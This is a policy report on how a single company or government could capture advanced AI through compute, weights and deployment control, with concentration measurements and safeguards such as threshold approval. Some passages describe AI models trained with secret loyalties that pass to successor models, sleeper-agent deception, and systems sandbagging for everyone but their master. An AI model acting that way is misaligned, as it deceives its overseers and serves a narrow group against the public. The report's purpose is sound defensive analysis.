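# Preventing One Actor from Dominating Advanced AI: Limits on Control of Compute, Model Weights and Deployment

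## What it would mean for one actor to capture advanced AI

One company, one government, or a few people inside either could come to control the most capable AI systems so firmly that nobody else could check, match or replace them. This is a problem in technology policy and political theory, and work on it draws on the study of monopolies and coups. AI also raises a concern new to both of those fields, because it may do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers, and so free whoever controls it from needing their consent.

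### From chips to customers

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, require large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run. This compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. A few hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own very large fleets of data centres, hold much of the world's compute.

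A developer trains a model by feeding it huge quantities of text, code and other data and adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Later training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses and whose instructions it puts first. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, and a developer can increase capacity by loading the same weights onto more chips.

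The first copy of a model is therefore very expensive, and each further copy costs very little. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, compares this cost structure to that of a natural monopoly. Deployment authority is the power to decide who, if anyone, may use the finished model, for what, and with which safeguards. It covers use inside the company, which often starts months before any public release. Customers then reach the model through a cloud service, an operating system or some other channel, and build their own software and routines around it.

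Control tends to consolidate at four points: compute, weights, deployment authority and downstream dependence. Downstream dependence means that customers could not replace their AI supplier within an acceptable time or at an acceptable cost. Different actors can control different points. A developer may hold the weights but rent all its chips from a cloud company that has no say in how the model is trained. A chief executive may personally own neither the weights nor the chips and still decide who gets to use the model. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, loosen control only over the weights, because running them at scale still requires many chips.

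### Capture and its milder relatives

Capture means that one actor gains lasting control over advanced AI, or over something it depends on, and others can no longer check or replace that actor. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define a related but worse outcome in which AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the new order entrenches itself until it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Capture requires only the acquisition and the entrenchment. A company that nobody could dislodge would have captured AI even if it treated everyone well, and people would have no remedy if it stopped doing so.

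Power is contestable when others can realistically challenge, match, refuse or remove it. For example, a court can overturn a decision, a rival can build an equal model, or a board can dismiss the chief executive. Friction is any built-in cost, delay, requirement for consent or disclosure, or available alternative that makes capture harder. A rule that two officers must approve any copying of the weights is friction, and so is a second supplier. Forethought argues that even obstacles a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts, because many people would take power if it were easy to get but would not work hard for it.

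Public debate often confuses capture with two lesser conditions, the milder of which is a large market share. A company can win most customers with a better product, and it will lose them if a better one appears and they are free to switch. Anthropic offers a usable test in the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It asks whether an actor gained power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and a free press still check that power, and whether the actor works in the open. Building better products passes this test, but hiding risks from regulators to gain a market advantage or planting hidden loyalties in AI systems does not.

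Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees, is a different problem from one actor capturing advanced AI. Many competing firms can benefit from it at once, and a legislature can fix it by rewriting the regulator's mandate. It matters here mainly because it could lead to that worse outcome, since a leading AI project could lobby for restrictions that fall on its rivals.

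The most serious case is an actor powerful enough to override a state's checks. Such an actor can ignore a court order or cancel an election, and nobody can stop it. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* attributes a legal system's hold to officials' expectations of one another. They follow the rules about what counts as law and who counts as a leader because they expect other officials to do the same. Unless he no longer needs the officials, a would-be autocrat has to upset many of those expectations at once.

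An actor can have a dominant product or a friendly regulator without having captured advanced AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

### The people who could say no

The usual explanation starts with the number of people that large projects need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Each of those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or talk to a journalist. Their leaders have to persuade, pay or frighten many of them, and some projects never start because too few people would cooperate.

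Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands": soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies, and citizens to comply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that existing autocracies face the same limit, because there are things the people who carry out repression will not do. He fears too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people running a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He counts AI companies among the actors to watch, and admits that this is awkward for him to say.

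If AI systems can do the work and obey whoever controls them, this limit disappears. Stead and Hobbs identify two groups who would lose leverage. The first is the ruling coalition that can remove a leader today, made up of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials in a government, or the board and top executives in a company. The second is everybody else, whose labour, spending and military service rulers depend on, and whose interests they therefore have to respect. Strikes, for example, would have little force if employers no longer needed workers. Forethought adds that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble one funded by oil, with less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

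Advanced AI would also make it far easier to turn wealth into labour. Hadshar explained why in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. A billionaire who wants more work done today must find willing people with the right skills, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising new workers takes decades. Getting more AI labour requires only more compute. Forethought calculates that one project could run between one and ten billion AI copies by 2030, each working about five times a human's hours, if AI systems match the human brain's computational efficiency by then. That assumption could be wrong by a very wide margin. But the argument holds even if the number is much smaller, because seizing power requires replacing only the people in a few institutions who would otherwise refuse to cooperate. Some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions.

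An AI system can also refuse to help someone seize power. Anthropic wants Claude to do so when the seizure is illegitimate, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But whoever controls further training can remove this refusal. When Forethought published its report, employees of AI companies already had access to "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails. The refusal holds only while someone independent guards the weights and the training process.

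### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar restate the argument as three risk factors. For each, they assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce puts one leader's orders above the law and every other authority. The three researchers do not expect this by default, since people would scrutinise any system that a government or army deployed, but they worry that it could get past that scrutiny. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a company's AI engineers obey any legal instruction, including one to tamper with the next model's loyalties, because no law forbids it. Good rules are hard to write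 because leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law permits.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. Models could pass it on to their successors. For example, an executive could tell the AI systems that build the company's next model to make it secretly loyal to him, and that model could do the same to the one after it. If the army buys the product several generations later, testing it at purchase may be too late. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, which gives the idea some experimental support. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. Detection will improve, but an outside auditor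 may have weaker AI than the company under audit and less access to the training data.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign. The AI does not have to be deployed in government. Fewer projects may have the strongest AI as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research for whoever automates it first, or as a government merges the leading projects. Access can also narrow within a project. Many researchers now need the newest model to do their jobs, but if AI replaces them, perhaps only the executives will still have access. A gap of a few months between internal use and public release would then matter much more than it does when progress is slow.

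The three factors reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce can install secret loyalties without any human knowing, and a big lead in capability makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal system can also underperform for everyone except its master, which gives him exclusive access to abilities that others believe they share. A safeguard aimed at one factor can miss the others entirely. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties does not address an army of robots openly designed to be loyal to the president.

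Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if labour's share of income shrinks and governments do not redistribute, the gains go to the owners of capital and land, and nobody else can win back influence through hard work. Hadshar adds that people could become less able to understand events. She describes a country that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, and a small group makes all the important decisions.

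### Grounds for doubt

Almost everyone loses if a tiny group takes control, including most people who are powerful now. Presidents, generals and rival chief executives would have both reason and means to resist, which 80,000 Hours considers a real reason for hope. Forethought sees this as the basis for a bargain, because no leader can be sure of ending up in control, and each therefore gains from protections against all the others.

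Hadshar replies that elites may not act in time. She told the interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to organisations with vast AI workforces. A project can conceal what its internal systems can do, and journalists and judges may come to rely on AI tools from the companies they are supposed to watch. The objection and the reply are compatible, since elites would resist what they could see. That is a reason to force disclosure early, while the people who would object still have some leverage.

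Competition alone might also prevent one actor from capturing advanced AI. The gains from automating AI research could taper off, letting laggards catch up, or a shift away from expensive training could let more companies reach the frontier. Companies competing for customers could keep releasing better models to the public. But even a short lead could be enough if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage. Forethought's examples are buying up more chips, lobbying against competitors and sabotaging them. Whether competition is enough depends mainly on how much AI accelerates the research that produces its successors, and how far behind rivals are when that acceleration begins.

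Amodei warns that several powers could each have strong AI, with none able to defeat the others, while each represses its own population, which has no comparable AI. Competition between AI projects may therefore protect a country from its neighbours but do little to protect citizens from their own government.

Other doubts concern the technology. A leader who suspected that his AI systems had aims of their own would hesitate to rely on them for a coup, though Forethought notes that he might still be tempted if the systems hid those aims. Hadshar conceded in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond that month's systems, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Past totalitarian regimes fell partly because rival states conquered or outperformed them. A single global power would have no rivals, so it might last longer.

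None of this is enough to estimate how likely this outcome is. 80,000 Hours calls it "far from guaranteed", and the argument that it could happen rests mostly on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios. There is historical evidence that rulers have needed helpers, but no example of a ruler who could do without them. Countermeasures also carry risks. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies makes it less likely that a company will seize power, but easier for a government to abuse its power.

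### Restricting access and spreading it

Any attempt to prevent capture must weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of concentrated power. A company that restricts a powerful model to itself or a few approved users denies it to people who would build a biological weapon. Amodei expects defence in biology to lag behind attack, because pathogens spread by themselves while defenders must organise detection, vaccines and treatment. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects that such restrictions leave a handful of private companies to decide who can work at the frontier. He takes the risks of misuse seriously but thinks the instinct to centralise has not been properly examined. Wider access would weaken those companies' control but also make the model easier for attackers to obtain. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*,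 an essay on artificial superintelligence, argues that the loss of rulers' need for cooperation also counts against openness. It claims that past balances of power held because rulers depended on the governed and knew little about them, so broad access to AI that can invent weapons and build better AI is unlikely to remain stable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither restricted nor broad access as automatically safe. Forethought recommends releasing strategic and other general-purpose abilities to the public wherever possible, and otherwise giving legislators, auditors and large numbers of employees the same access as the chief executive.

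## Measuring who controls compute, models and access

Whether it is wiser to restrict access to advanced AI or to spread it depends partly on who controls it now. No public register records this, but an outsider can work out a good deal from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Someone designing safeguards can use them in five steps:

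1. Choose one layer: compute, weights, deployment authority or the supply to customers.
2. List everyone who holds part of it, including parent companies, landlords and large investors.
3. Record separately what each actor owns, what it rents and what it can switch off.
4. Calculate each actor's share, and state the total.
5. Take away the largest actor and see who could carry on. Then suppose that it stays and turns hostile.

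The company that owns compute, the one that rents it and the one that can switch off a service running on it are often not the same. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). When Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, Microsoft could stop the service, and OpenAI may have no power to move the chips to other work.

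### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google's share was equal to the capacity of roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips.

In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each vendor has sold, mostly from the revenue in company accounts. It then divides the chips among buyers using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Since many of these inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median result with a 90% range. It converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can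 perform per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

This unit can mislead because chips with the same peak speed may perform differently on real work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute had grown only 2.6-fold.

The ownership figures also have gaps. Epoch credits a data centre to the technology company associated with it, even if outside investors own part of it or lenders hold it as collateral. Epoch cannot name the buyers who own a large minority of chips. Its estimates for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips, which may be numerous. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion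 of corresponding exports.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic would look negligible in a list of compute owners, so in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the medians and Epoch's main estimate of the compute operating worldwide, 16 million H100-equivalents.

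| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
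| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

A developer with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Even so, the five developers together used only about 38% of the world's operating compute. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose which posts and ads people see, among other things.

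The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, though cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

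For Google DeepMind, Epoch started with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were running, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% involves a lot of guesswork, because Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch calls its similar assumption about Meta "pretty rough". SpaceXAI is easier to estimate because its parent, SpaceX, has described its data centres in stock-market filings. The documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI instead of 615,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

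Nobody outside the two companies can therefore be sure whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. The figures are also a year old, and the industry changes quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### Where they are

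Epoch's country data track where chips are delivered, regardless of who owns them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch's researchers relied mainly on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that assembles finished chips. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of export controls.

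A chip's location does not settle which government controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations on Swiss soil account for only one. Vietnam holds one position through its companies and four through factories and other operations on its territory. Hosting a company's headquarters or its operations gives a government some options, but neither is enough to establish control. The claim that the US government controls 72% of the world's compute would require evidence that it could direct or shut down the private data centres on its soil.

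### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities often summarise a set of shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Squaring gives large actors much more weight than small ones.

Among the five developers alone, the HHI is 28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0², or about 2,220. If their shares are instead calculated from the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, the five contribute only about 325 to the HHI. The other 62% of compute adds to this, but nobody knows by how much. If 20 users split that 62% equally, the total would be about 515. Epoch's world total is also uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. With Epoch's lower estimate of 12 million, the five would contribute about 580.

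Other ways of dividing up the chips give very different results:

| What is counted | Largest known share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the five developers | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,220 |
| Compute used worldwide | OpenAI, 11% | about 325 from the five, plus the rest |
| Compute owned worldwide | Google, 25% | at least 1,160 |
| Compute sold, by chip designer | Nvidia, 65% | at least 4,200 |
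| Compute by country of arrival | United States, 72% | at least 5,280 |

The ownership figure assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle equally split what remains of the 71% after Google's quarter and Meta's tenth, which gives the lowest possible total. Nvidia's share comes from Epoch's estimate that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

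Merger guidelines provide thresholds for judging concentration. The 2023 US guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger there is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. Under the European Commission's more lenient 2004 guidelines for mergers between competitors, the Commission is unlikely to object if the index ends up below 1,000, between 1,000 and 2,000 with an increase of less than 250, or above 2,000 with an increase of less than 150. Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines* explains that in April 2026 the Commission published a draft that would replace its 2004 and 2008 guidelines once adopted. The draft applies the same thresholds to every type of merger and drops a 30% market-share safe harbour for mergers between companies that do not compete directly, according to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability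 at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September that the final text was still due by the end of the year.

If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, the HHI would rise by twice the product of their shares. Among the five developers, that is 2 × 19.4 × 10.0, or about 390 points, far beyond both the American and the European limits. In the worldwide count, it is 2 × 7.4 × 3.8, or about 57 points, and the merger would probably pass without objection. The difference comes entirely from the choice of market.

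A real authority would define the market by what customers could buy instead, and would usually count sales rather than chips in use. Someone worried about capture needs to test whether an actor could use its chips to match or check the leader in the time available. A company that uses its chips to recommend videos probably could not, unless it also had researchers able to train a frontier model. By that test, the narrow market is more accurate for developers, though it may be too narrow if a hyperscaler could build a strong laboratory within a year or two.

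The thresholds also apply only to mergers, so they don't cover a company that grows by buying more chips or signing a rental contract. Whether an American deal must be reported to the authorities in advance depends on size rather than concentration. The reporting threshold starts at $133.9 million for deals closing from 17 February 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced*.

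### How quickly shares could change

In May 2026 Epoch AI gave a deliberately naive illustration of where the trend could lead. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their amount every year, while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8. If the two companies have equal shares, their combined contribution to the HHI rises from 200 to 3,200 over the 4.8 years.

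The result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers would need about seven years to reach 80%. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in total capacity slowed to that rate and the two developers kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

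The projection cannot hold for long. In the first year, everyone else's compute still grows 2.75-fold. By the fifth it grows only 1.3-fold, and some months later the two developers would need more chips than exist. At that point they could grow only as fast as the industry can build. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers. The more useful lesson for anyone designing friction is that a 20% share can become dominant within five years, a typical term for a long cloud contract.

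### Taking away the largest actor

The procedure ends with a removal test because shares do not show who depends on whom. If Google, the largest owner, vanished, about a quarter of the world's compute would go with it, and Google DeepMind would lose nearly everything it runs on. Anthropic would lose the chips it rents from Google. OpenAI would keep most of its capacity because it rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company.

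Removing OpenAI, probably the largest user, would instead leave the chips it uses in place, and their owners could rent them to someone else. The damage would fall on OpenAI's customers, around a billion people, some of whom could switch suppliers more easily than others.

Suppose instead that Google stays and turns hostile. On Epoch's median estimates, Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which Google DeepMind used 1.6 million. If Google stopped renting chips to outsiders and shut down its other AI work, it could give DeepMind roughly twice the compute that OpenAI had. This is an extreme case, because Google would have to break contracts and wreck parts of its own business. But no one could infer the possibility from DeepMind's 10% share of the world's compute alone.

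A hostile cloud provider could also harm a single customer. Anthropic is widely reported to be the main or only user of an Amazon campus in Indiana that had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion over a decade on up to five gigawatts of Amazon's compute, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately, with an option on up to $20 billion more. Amazon would damage its own investment by cutting Anthropic off, but the investment also makes it harder to count the two companies as independent actors.

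Some competitors rent computing capacity directly from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI count as three competitors in the HHI, yet SpaceX could hurt the other two by withholding capacity when the contracts allow it. Doing so would lose SpaceX a great deal of income and would do limited harm to Google, which has a far larger fleet of its own chips.

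The test should include the time needed to find a replacement provider. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and the price of renting them had risen by about 30% earlier in the year. A developer that lost its compute provider would have to outbid others for available chips and then pay to move its software.

Every developer in the table also depends on the same few suppliers. If chip packaging in Taiwan stopped, chips already in data centres would keep working, but almost nobody could add more. That would keep challengers from catching up, and whoever already owned the most chips would benefit most. Counting developers or cloud companies would not reveal this dependence, because it lies further up the supply chain.

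### Models that outsiders cannot see

The more useful measures of who controls weights or deployment are how many independent actors have a model close to the best, and how many people must agree before anyone can use or withdraw it. Percentage shares are a poor measure because weights are easy to copy and one person may decide on every release.

Public scores help with the first count. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Open-weight models lag by some months. But the ranking covers only models that outsiders can test. If a company kept a much stronger model for its own staff, the published scores would still show a close race. Forethought warned about this kind of exclusive access. The removal test would also fail, because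 outsiders would not know which actor to remove.

A company's internal use of compute is indirect evidence of how its AI development is changing. A company that suddenly moves chips from serving customers to research may be training something new or relying more on AI to do its research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. It included a first set of figures and plans to let independent evaluators check them from inside the company. Without that access, outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic's reports about itself.

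### Publishing training compute

A narrower proposal could take effect sooner. On 7 December 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) called for AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models. Ritchie (2026), who co-wrote the proposal, points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already have to calculate this figure for regulators and could release it within a day.

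Outside estimates are a weak substitute, since they can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more and about half the notable models have none. The gaps are worst at the frontier, where almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough figure and no company has reported one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that large developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

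Bachler's main argument is about the speed of progress. More compute requires factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build, whereas better methods face no such limits. The distinction also matters for contestability, because giving rivals more chips could close the gap if the leader is ahead due to having more chips, but a rival with just as many chips could still fall behind if the lead comes from secret methods.

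Disclosing training compute would reveal only part of what a company does with its chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could publish an accurate figure for every released model and still leave out its unreleased models and most of its research compute.

A fuller record of computing use is possible, but it would be harder to trust. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, including the type of chip, the hours used, the user and the purpose, and publish totals for each kind of use. They designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it could also reveal a large secret project. They concede that a company strongly motivated to cheat could defeat the basic version, for instance by mislabelling its work. They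 argue that stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. For a developer the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, that is still about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as much as OpenAI's whole fleet two years earlier.

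## Choosing the kind of friction and counting its cost

Each obstacle blocks only some routes to capture, so finding out who controls advanced AI does not settle what to do about it. For example, requiring two officers to approve any copying of the weights does not stop a company from keeping its best model to itself, and having a second supplier does not stop an executive from secretly retraining his own company's model.

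Friction comes in five kinds: required consent, delay, disclosure, capable rivals and the ability to leave. For each, a designer has to ask which route to dominance it blocks, who could remove it, and how much speed, money or safety would be lost. Designers can easily neglect the second question, which matters because the person best placed to capture advanced AI often runs the safeguards.

### Five kinds of friction

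*Needed consent* means an action cannot go ahead until other people approve it. It stops a leader from acting alone, such as an executive who wants a copy of the model without guardrails. Forethought recommends dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the weights.

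Whoever appoints the approvers can usually remove them. A company can easily adopt or drop an internal policy, while a law is hard to pass and hard to repeal. Contracts are useful because neither side can change them alone, so a government that buys AI cannot rewrite the supplier's terms of service on its own. The main drawback of requiring consent is delay. Technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research, and any of these runs could strip out the guardrails, but requiring signatures for all of them would slow the whole company.

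*Delay*, a compulsory wait between a decision and its effect, prevents surprise. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* and said that surprise matters so much because soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and count on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the others oppose it, because the opponents do not know how many people agree with them. A delay of a few days would give them time to find out.

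Delay is harmful in an emergency, for example when a developer needs to withdraw a faulty model at once. A designer can limit this harm by delaying only the actions that extend someone's power, such as making new copies or replacing keyholders. But anyone who can declare an emergency or reset the timer can remove the delay.

*Disclosure* blocks routes that depend on secrecy, including an unannounced lead in capability. Forethought wants AI companies to reveal what they train their internal models to do, what those models can do, and who uses them with how much compute. If full publication would help attackers or expose trade secrets, the public would get a redacted version, and several trusted bodies, including legislators from every major party, would get the complete one. Companies can weaken disclosure by leaving things out, so auditors need enough access to check both the facts and the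 redactions. Disclosure takes little time, but it stops nobody unless some recipients have the power to act on the information.

*Capable rivals* keep any one actor from having exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that they also have the expertise to notice a competitor's misconduct and a reason to expose it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Davidson told the AXRP podcast that two laboratories could provide much of the benefit if they trained their systems separately. Each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut the robot down.

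An executive cannot abolish an outside competitor by changing company policy, but a merger, nationalisation of the industry, or a leading company pulling too far ahead could remove one. Competition also has drawbacks because rivals duplicate each other's spending, give thieves more places to steal weights, and may race each other.

*The ability to leave* protects customers, employees and governments from a supplier that exploits their dependence. The supplier can weaken it with long contracts and incompatible software, and customers can lose it if they let their skills and backup systems lapse. Keeping it means paying for an alternative that may rarely be used.

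People also have no reason to leave until they know something is wrong. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it in 2026. A customer who didn't know about the policy would probably have blamed the model or themselves for the worse answers.

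### Three consents out of five

Threshold approval is a form of needed consent in which an action requires at least *k* of *n* independent parties to agree. Suppose that five people hold keys to a model's weights, and any three of them can authorise a copy. An attacker has a 10% chance of suborning each keyholder by bribery, threats or deception, and success with one makes no difference to the others. The attack works if at least three give way:

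- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is about 0.0086, or just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder.

A single event could also turn all five keyholders together, such as a threat of dismissal from their common employer or tampering with the software they all use. If that event has a 5% chance of happening, the probability of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058, nearly seven times as high. Requiring four consents out of seven reduces it only to 0.053. Keeping the original five keyholders and halving the shared risk reduces it to 0.033, so making keyholders more independent helps far more than adding more of them.

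| Consents needed | Attack succeeds, no shared event | Attack succeeds, 5% shared event | Legitimate action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 5.3% | 0.27% |

The last column assumes that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable, losing the key or refusing without good reason.

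Cryptocurrency businesses have used threshold approval for years, and thieves have shown how it fails. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, describes the theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Without having to bribe anyone, the thieves tampered with an outside company's software that Bybit used to prepare and display transfers, so all the signers approved what looked like a normal transaction. More signers looking at the same display would probably have made no difference. The study's recommendations include checking transactions on independent devices.

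In April 2026 the trading platform Drift lost $285 million. The attackers had spent months posing as a trading firm and winning the trust of people at Drift. They then got members of its Security Council to pre-sign transactions that looked routine but handed over the council's powers. Less than a week before the theft, the council had changed its rules to require only two signatures out of five, with no delay. Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends at least three out of five, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours for critical operations. Fortune (2026) reported that industry experts suspected North Korea. The keyholders of a frontier model should expect attackers who are just as patient and well funded.

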